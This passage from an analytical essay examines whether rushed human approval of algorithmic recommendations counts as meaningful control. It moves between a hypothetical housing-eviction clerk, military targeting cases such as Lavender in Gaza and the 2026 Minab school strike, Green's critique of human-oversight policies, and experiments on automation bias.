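### How much time and information is enough?

An obvious objection is that the view sets no threshold, so it doesn't help a manager who has to set a quota. If fifteen seconds is too little for Mr Haddad, it is unclear whether one minute or ten would be enough. Sterz and colleagues concede this. They say that effectiveness comes in degrees, that they keep words such as "sufficient" deliberately vague because contexts differ, and that how much is enough is an important question beyond the scope of their paper.

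A vague standard can still settle many cases, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs make a man bald. The four conditions also suggest a way to find a threshold for a particular job, which is to list the facts that ought to change the answer, such as a late benefit payment or a child in hospital, and time how long a competent person needs to find them. If that takes six minutes, a quota that allows forty seconds is too fast. No amount of time is enough if the approver can't reach those facts, so an hour with the same screen would not help Anna.

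For the same reason, a minimum review time would be a weak remedy by itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl thinks that time limits and other rules that make people engage critically with a system's output may reduce the risks but are unlikely to be enough. A reviewer may not notice a mistake that matches their assumptions, however long they look. Greipl's example is a system that treats an unusual gait as a sign of a threat and flags a civilian with a disability.

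### Experts who judge in an instant

Some people judge well quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe the overseer of a factory robot who sees it about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they allow that others might call it an instinctive reaction. They also expect experienced doctors to be better than novices at noticing a wrong diagnosis. If a split-second act can be a decision, speed alone doesn't prevent an approval from being one.

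That is correct, and people who hold the view should stop treating time as the whole problem. But the factory overseer can act quickly because she sees the robot and the worker and recognises what is happening. That kind of expertise doesn't help an approver whose screen leaves out what they need to recognise. Even experts who see the evidence can go wrong, like the radiologists whose accuracy fell when the software suggested a bad score. The overseer's reflex is also to refuse, so if she is mistaken, the factory loses some production, whereas a mistaken reflexive approval lets the harm happen.

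Another challenge is that critics compare the rushed approver with an imaginary human who is calm, fair and thorough. The laws of war presuppose a rational decision-maker, and Greipl herself doubts that one exists. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) asks whether Renic and Schwarz reject all comparisons between humans and machines or only believe that the machines would always lose. In the passages it quotes, they seem to say both. If the software makes fewer mistakes than a careful person would, slowing Anna down might lead to more wrongful evictions.

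This is a serious objection to requiring slow human review everywhere, but it doesn't make a rushed approval a decision. A city that trusts its software more than its clerks can say so openly and take responsibility for the evictions itself, without having Anna approve them.

### Whether the view excuses too much

The strongest objection is that this view gives an excuse to people who should have refused. People can easily claim they were rushed, and there is evidence that being rushed changes behaviour a great deal. Brink's *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* describes an experiment in which seminary students on their way to give a talk, in some cases about the Good Samaritan, passed a man slumped in a doorway, apparently in need of medical help. Of those who believed they were early, 63% helped him, compared with 45% of those who thought they were on time and 10% of those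 who thought they were late.

Brink doesn't think the late students have an excuse, because the experiment shows what people in a hurry do, not what they are able to do. He makes the same point about Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 62.5% of participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. When the experimenter gave instructions from outside the room, only 20% gave the maximum shock. When participants chose the level themselves, 95% did not go past the learner's first protest. Different people took part in each version, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that most of those who obeyed were able to stop.

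Brink accepts a full or partial excuse for some wrongs that soldiers commit in the heat of battle, where they must decide in an instant amid noise, exhaustion and grief. He is sceptical about extending it to other wartime wrongs, such as those committed by guards in military prisons. The excuse seems even harder to extend to an office worker with a noon deadline, whose conditions are less like combat than a prison guard's.

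If Brink is right, being rushed rarely excuses anyone, so the view has to rest on what the approver could not find out. Its supporters also tend to confuse the claim that the approver made no judgement with the claim that she is not to blame. A clerk who has the file open and an hour to spare, but approves the decision without reading the file, has made no judgement about the tenant and is fully to blame for that, because she had every opportunity to make one.

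Anna's case is harder to judge. She could not have known about Mr Haddad's letter, so it would be unfair to blame her for misjudging him. But she knew she was approving evictions without seeing the tenants' side. She could have asked for access to the letters, or told her manager in writing that she was not really reviewing anything. How much blame she deserves for keeping quiet depends on what she would have risked by speaking up and how many mornings she had already worked this way.

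## The view that control belongs to the whole process

Other people chose the software, left the tenants' letters off Anna's screen and decided that ninety cases should be done by noon. Those decisions had settled most of what would happen to Mr Haddad before she sat down. On the third view, we should therefore judge everything the organisation did, including Anna's click.

Supporters of this view can agree that a rushed approval may involve no judgement. They argue that this does not always matter, because other people may have made the judgement earlier, with more time and better information.

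### A pilot who never sees the target

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), the legal researcher Merel Ekelhof describes a routine mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation of which weapons to use. The bombs steer by GPS. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, the computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses a switch.

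In that weather the pilot is unlikely to see the compound or anything around it. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. By the standards critics apply to Anna, this approval is almost meaningless. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense.

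Yet few people would describe an ordinary bombing raid as out of human control. According to an article on the legal website Just Security, a fighter pilot has meaningful control even when firing at an aircraft too far away to see, with only sensor data and perhaps seconds to decide. Ekelhof thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has control. She would ask whether the military organisation controls its critical decisions about targets.

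### Where the judging happens

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, follows a target through NATO's planning process. Before it starts, the member states set political aims and approve broad kinds of target, such as air defences or supply depots. Six phases follow:

1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives.
2. Staff analyse possible targets, check the intelligence, test each target against the objectives and the law, and rank them.
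3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed back into the first phase.

The pilot's switch comes in the fifth phase of targeting, after several staffs have reviewed the target and a board that can include legal and political advisers has discussed it with the commander. According to Ekelhof, intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90% of the targeting work. Analysing a complicated target, such as an oil refinery and everything that depends on it, can take months. A pilot can't repeat that work in the cockpit, and the job wasn't designed to require it.

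Ekelhof calls this distributed control, meaning control spread over many people, and sometimes technologies, at different stages. She doesn't dismiss the pilot's role. If a target turns up during the mission, the pilot may play a very different part in keeping the attack lawful, and may get so little briefing that they don't know what kind of target it is. The example therefore fits planned strikes best.

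This view also depends on people using their judgement in the earlier phases. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing". She adds that targeting could turn into a game of Whac-A-Mole if an army runs out of prepared targets in the first days or weeks of a war. Planners now use software too. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Israeli systems that "bank" targets before a conflict, and American use of the Maven Smart System to manage and even automate targeting workflows. A staff officer in the second phase may now be looking at a screen much like Anna's.

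Distributed control is a good defence of the pilot, because other people studied that particular compound before the mission. The same defence is poor for Anna's office because nobody studied Mr Haddad's case. The buyers studied the software, and the managers studied the monthly totals.

### Tracking and tracing

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the idea of meaningful human control dates from a 2013 report by Article 36 and still has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that any system must meet to be under such control. It starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a person is responsible for an action if the way she came to it responds to reasons and is her own. She need not have been able to bring about a different outcome,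 as in Frankfurt's example. The paper extends the theory from one mind to a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. We can test for this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different, an approach borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system for detecting children at a target should report them if, and only if, they are there. Its behaviour should then change to suit the commander's reasons.

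A system can produce good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an algorithm that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from the way we trace blame back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but we blame him for choosing to drink when he knew he would drive.

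Suppose the city wants Anna's office to evict only tenants who could pay their rent and don't. The software recommends "Terminate" for Mr Haddad, whose housing benefit came late. It would recommend the same if he had received the money on time and spent it on a holiday. The software relies on arrears, much as the wolf detector relied on snow, and not on whether the tenant could pay, so it does not track the city's reason.

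Anna is also part of the system, and if she could read the letter, she could supply the information the software lacks. Because she can't, the system as a whole fails. The city could fix this particular failure without her by connecting the software to the city's records of benefit payments.

Suppose the engineer who built the software knows it ignores late benefits but assumes the clerks check for them, while the director of housing knows she answers for evictions but believes the software checks. The tracing condition is not met, because it requires one person to know both what the software misses and that they answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Connecting the benefit records would leave this gap open, and another fault could go unnoticed. The director could close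 the gap by finding out what the software leaves out before she authorises its use.

Read literally, the tracing condition is too easy to meet. A junior engineer might meet it by understanding the software perfectly and feeling terrible about it, yet have no power to change anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a better version elsewhere in the paper, which requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes.

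Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, which is why we can blame her for the attack.

The conditions also don't require anyone to approve each action. Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that weapons may lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if the state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can have control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that present procedures are enough. A general would have to understand the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, and how easily an enemy could tamper with it. Assigning her that duty doesn't mean she can carry it out or will feel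 responsible for what the weapon does.

### How a human overseer can make a bad system look safe

Organisations can also use the person at the end of a process to avoid questions about the rest of it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He thinks all three approaches assume that people can reliably oversee algorithms, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

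For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from an algorithm's advice, but typically to detain people it had recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can also backfire, as it did with the clinicians who chose antidepressants.

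The evidence is mixed. Green mentions a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Reviewers in Michigan may also have stopped some false accusations of fraud. Concluding that oversight can't work would therefore be too strong, but Green's recommendation depends only on the weaker claim that an agency should not assume oversight works until somebody has checked.

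Second, Green argues that these policies legitimise bad algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. He argues that there is no reason to use the score unless it may change a sentence, in which case the court's own worries about errors and due process remain.

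In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have done better, but they became a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the people who had chosen to buy and use the system.

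Green concludes that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they distrust it so much that they want staff to override it often. This goes a little far, because an unreliable first step is acceptable if the second step brings new evidence. Doctors, for example, use screening tests with many false alarms because a better test follows before anyone operates. Neither the Detroit investigation nor Anna's screen brought new evidence.

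### Testing the oversight before relying on it

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must earn permission to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. He would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It can rely mostly on software if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, but people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

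The agency must also test the people and the algorithm together, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. After launch, it must keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public discussion and the council's approval.

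The city could easily have run such a test in Anna's office. It could have included fifty recommendations it knew were wrong in a trial, some of them for tenants with late benefits, and counted how many the clerks caught while reviewing ninety cases a morning. If they had caught only two, the city could not have presented its clerks as a safeguard.

The second stage is the weak point because councillors can rubber-stamp too. They may get a long technical report on the day of the vote, written by the department that wants the software. Green concedes that robust public participation remains an open challenge. Still, nobody outside the office sees Anna's ninety clicks, while a council approves a system once and in public, and a journalist or a tenants' group can read the report before the vote.

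Green adds that if reviewers caught every mistake, an agency would find it easier to defend a system that is unjust even when it is accurate.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described an accumulation of small failures, not a single catastrophic decision. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

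The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a separate system. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The teams that work to reduce civilian harm had not reviewed the site.

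These accounts come from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not released its report, so details may change. If the accounts are right, the Minab strike is close to the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about, in which users overestimate a system and its makers don't see themselves as responsible for the result. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

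The case partly supports the process view, because the old listing and the missing review came earlier in the process, and a more conscientious person at the launch controls probably could not have saved the school. But it also shows the view's danger, since describing the failures as an "accumulation" implies that nobody in particular did anything very wrong and lets each person in the chain blame the next.

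Defenders can reply that people who share the work can each be fully to blame for the result, just as two burglars who carry off a piano together are each guilty of the whole theft. This helps in practice only if an organisation names the responsible people in advance, such as the officer who must keep the database current and the one who can stop a target list from going out. According to Zee News, Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-checks the underlying intelligence and has already found anomalies. The function may improve tracking, but the organisation would still have to decide who is responsible for the next mistake.

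### The case that nobody foresaw

Rules made earlier in the process can't cover every case. As Green says, algorithms follow fixed rules and can't adapt to novel or marginal cases, and Ekelhof accepts that military planners never know everything about a target. If a family takes shelter in the compound after the commander has approved the strike, the pilot above the clouds won't see them and will bomb it.

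An organisation can reduce the risk by limiting where it uses a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving driverless cars their own lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the housing office could avoid using the software for households with a child in hospital or a dispute over benefits. But each exclusion covers only a problem that somebody has already thought of.

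Another objection is that the person affected gets no individual consideration. A committee's approval of the software's error rate last spring may not reassure Mr Haddad much. Green cites work arguing that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context, though he accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. Defenders of the process view have a decent answer for planned strikes, because the staff and the board can examine a target for far longer than the pilot could. They have no such answer for Mr Haddad until somebody reads his letter. Letting him appeal afterwards is a poor substitute because, as Green points out, appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use them.

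The most promising reply is to review fewer cases more thoroughly. If Anna works from nine until noon, she has two minutes for each of ninety cases. With only nine cases, she would have twenty minutes for each, enough to read a letter and make a phone call. But someone has to choose the nine. Software that ignores late benefits will not flag Mr Haddad's case as doubtful, and a random sample of one case in ten will probably miss it.

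The office could avoid this choice by having the software send the other eighty-one reminders or offers of payment plans, which do little damage if they go to the wrong person. No tenant would then lose a home without a full review. The city would recover some rent later than it does now and would lose some entirely.

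## Whether time pressure removes the option to refuse

Giving Anna twenty minutes per file instead of two helps only if lack of time is what stops her from refusing. The best-known account of rushed approvals comes from Gaza, where an Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person software had marked as a target. A lot depends on what he was checking in those 20 seconds and why he had no longer, though critics often cite the number as if it settled the matter.

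### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

Abraham's *'Lavender'* describes software that the Israeli army allegedly used to pick out people to kill. +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published it in April 2024. The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. Anyone whose score reached the army's threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior, though the army didn't necessarily attack everyone marked. The number marked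 depended on the threshold, and a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army lowered it on days with too few targets.

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted approval to kill a man in his home had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. Target lists then had a few dozen names. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, and officers could not carry out the old procedure for tens of thousands of people.

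About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged it right about a person's link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it didn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, whereas four of the six sources supported the figure of 37,000.

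Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian deaths. The sources said software also produced this estimate, by taking the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled.

Twenty seconds is long enough to tell whether a voice is a man's, but that check did not help with the mistakes B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Other sources mentioned mistakes involving police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name. All the men among these people would have passed the check, however long B. listened. So although he could spare a woman, he had hardly any practical way to spare a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

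If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it even by the army's own standard. The rate may have been higher on days when the army lowered the threshold, because a lower score is weaker evidence. One source also said that the boundary of who counted as a Hamas operative was vague, which makes any single figure for accuracy hard to interpret. (What an officer's knowledge of the error rate implies for his guilt is a separate question.)

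Some of the sources defended the system. One of them, B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

### The Israeli army's denial

The Israeli army rejects this account. In its reply to The Guardian, it says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes what the newspaper asked about as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives it may attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. It also says commanders must assess the military advantage and expected harm to civilians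 for each strike. The army rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of the reply is compatible with what the officers said, because it mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did. Staff in a hurry can reduce an "independent examination" to listening for a man's voice. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the army had software that scored people as likely militants.

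Abraham has some support on that point from inside the army. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army ranks the results and sets a threshold, and he stressed that people make the decisions. He seems not to have named Lavender, and his example came from 2021, so the lecture doesn't show how officers worked after October 2023.

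The army can fairly point out that six anonymous officers may not be typical. The officers also disagree on some points. E. said the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two of the war and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. If so, there would have been little time for the practice B. describes, because the blanket approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war. The army's reply doesn't give a minimum review time or the number of targets rejected, either of which would help outsiders judge whether its directives worked.

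Later reporting has narrowed the dispute but has not independently confirmed the 20-second figure. Within days, an army spokesman was defending the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024), so the argument is now about what the software did and how people used it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that nobody can fully test +972's claims unless the army opens its systems, but says the evidence suggests more interest in speed than accuracy.

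### What a longer review would have cost

We can estimate how much time better reviews would have taken by supposing that officers reviewed all 37,000 people once. This gives an upper bound, because 37,000 was a peak and the army didn't attack everyone on the list. The last column shows how many reviewers the army would have needed to finish in six weeks, roughly the time from the start of the war to the first ceasefire, if each worked twelve hours a day without a day off.

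| Time for each person | Total time for 37,000 people | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | about 1,230 hours | 3 |
| 20 minutes | about 12,300 hours | 25 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 147 |

Lengthening each review from 20 seconds to 20 minutes would have taken about 24 more people, which is a lot for a housing office but not for an army at war. The table understates the resources needed, since reviewers need training, language skills and access to raw intelligence, and nobody judges well in the twelfth hour of a shift. Twenty minutes might also be too little to establish that a man is a militant. But even two hours per review would have taken fewer than 150 people, so it's hard to argue that the war made 20-second reviews necessary.

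The officer who thought junior militants didn't merit the manpower was rationing analysts' time much as the army rationed its bombs. According to three of the sources, the army used cheap unguided bombs on junior suspects and kept precise ones for more important targets. Rationing by military value makes sense for bombs but less sense for checks, because checks are meant to find people who have no military value. The loss to a civilian's family is the same whatever rank the software mistakenly gives him.

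The army did not use all the time it had. One source recalled learning that a target was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Somebody could have checked again during those seven hours. The sources also said that, to save time, the army stopped checking whom its strikes on junior suspects had killed. But that check was not urgent, because the bomb had already fallen, and it would have let the army find out whether the 90% figure still held.

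Time pressure is unavoidable when waiting would itself cause the harm and neither planning nor extra staff could have provided more time. Otherwise, someone has created it by hiring too few people or setting too fast a tempo. A single strike can involve both kinds. Nobody can determine a week ahead whether a man will be in his house on a given night, and the answer may be out of date within an hour. But an analyst could usually have started checking whether he was a militant long before the strike, and Lavender's approvers were no longer required to check this.

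### Petrov and the missile warning

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. A missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, regardless of how many staff the centre had, and Soviet leaders needed part of that time to decide how to respond.

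Petrov reported a false alarm. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he had decided within about five minutes, while the screens were still flashing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

Petrov's job was to pass on or reject a machine's warning that others might act on, not to decide whether to fire. That is close to an approver's job. His case shows that a few minutes can be enough to refuse, even under extreme pressure and while the machine keeps repeating its warning.

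But he had more to go on than the alarm. He expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. He was never certain, but he had reasons for doubt that came from outside the system. Without them, he could have done little better than guess in the same five minutes. B., by contrast, had no independent information about whether a man was a militant, and nobody had asked him to look for any.

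We also remember Petrov because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real attack would have had the same option to refuse and used it badly. Petrov's shortage of time was also partly a political choice. The missile's flight time was fixed, but a state can plan to survive a first strike and retaliate later, for example by keeping missiles on submarines, so that nobody has to decide within half an hour. The crew of a ship under missile attack has less room for such planning and may have only seconds to veto a defensive shot.

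### Review times in the Iran campaign

No official body or major news organisation has established how long anyone spent reviewing a target in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The campaign ought to provide better evidence, since it was larger and more recent and has drawn the attention of Congress and the United Nations. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab.

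Officials have instead offered descriptions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor, calls the time operators had to review targets "exceedingly small" but gives no figure. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the government's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. The last two statements are about the speed of the whole organisation, which doesn't establish how long people had to check the targets, since software can compile a list in minutes whether reviewers then get a week or no time at all.

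The number of strikes doesn't show how long each review took, because many teams work at once and staff may have studied a fixed target years before the war. More than 13,000 targets in 38 days comes to an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 300 to 500 a day from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. On the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, the average was one every 86 seconds.

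Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article drawing on the Financial Times, reports a goal of making 1,000 good decisions an hour, attributed to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while a hundred people sharing the work would have six minutes.

Newsbeast also quotes Jessica Dorsey, Bo's co-author on military speed, as saying that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria. American forces struck that many targets in Iran in four days. Each target must have received less attention unless the number of reviewers grew as fast or they did much more of the work in advance, though nobody outside the military knows how much less.

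In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing usual practice, which doesn't prove that anyone reviewed this site. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the school as a target, but they had no official answer by late March (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Cooper has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). If so, someone had the formal power to refuse, but may not have had time to use it.

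### Whether more time would have saved the school

Haste was only part of what went wrong in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 and others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the targeting database. Those reviewers were not rushing through a list just before a war. More time would have helped the last reviewer only if she had used it to do more than reread the same database entry.

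She would not have needed much more than an hour if she had looked in the right place. Albergotti reports that public information showed a school on the site, and that even a search of Iranian business listings turned it up. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare them with older pictures to notice the change. He concludes that people were to blame and that AI might have caught the mistake. He may be right about this error, although some staff had counted on Maven to catch such mistakes and it did not catch this one.

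The people most likely to have looked in the right place had mostly lost their jobs. The Los Angeles Times reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than twenty people, and that the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, fell from ten to one. Officials also chose to leave that team out of the planning. Its members map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. It is unclear whether they would have recognised the school, but removing them reduced the time available for such work, just as a shorter deadline would have.

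The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and an attack spread over a month would have lost the advantage of surprise. That justifies carrying out many strikes on the first day, but not rushing the checks on fixed buildings such as the school, because the United States chose the date of the attack and could have checked them beforehand. By contrast, a commander may have to act within minutes on incomplete information when a mobile missile launcher is about to fire.

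UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. A judgment of what was feasible should take into account earlier decisions about staffing and the pace of operations, not only the staff on duty that week. Otherwise, an army could reduce its own duty of care by cutting its budget and dismissing the people who do careful checks.

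Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help a rushed reviewer a lot if the software reliably finds the rare entry that needs an hour of review, but it could also become another tool that she assumes is right. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of operations afterwards. He added that militaries don't get AI features that prevent harm to civilians because they rarely ask for them.

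### Experiments on deference and time limits

Reports from wars can't separate the effect of time from other factors, so experiments are useful. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues put more than 500 people in charge of a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each labeled as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its label, and they had to say which it showed and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change their minds.

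The robot's advice was random, but participants usually reversed their decisions when it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, and had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

The study is better evidence about uncertainty than about time pressure, although it is often cited for the latter. The researchers did not compare a rushed group with an unhurried one. Participants could not look at the marked picture again, so they had only a fading memory to weigh against the machine's confident answer, and more time to think would not have let them see the picture again. However, they had to commit to their own answer before hearing the machine's, a protection Anna lacks.

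Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a less gloomy result. In a surveillance task, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. How hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

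If this holds for soldiers, the riskiest approver may be someone who took a short course on AI and came away impressed. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, where nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment was also about who trusts AI and when, and it did not compare different deadlines.

Researchers who do vary the deadline find that it matters. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI system's prediction of whether a student would pass or fail, and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds to make their own. When the AI was wrong, people with more time were more likely to disagree with it. The student's details were also on the screen, so people had information to consider in the extra seconds, whereas B. had nothing comparable.

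*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) studied people solving logic puzzles with AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds of assistance were most useful, and people who tended to rely too much on the AI used the assistance differently from those who didn't. A single time limit for a whole office may therefore work for some reviewers and not others. But puzzles and exam results are very different from decisions about evictions and air strikes, and these experiments can't show how many minutes a reviewer needs.

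### What the evidence means for the three views

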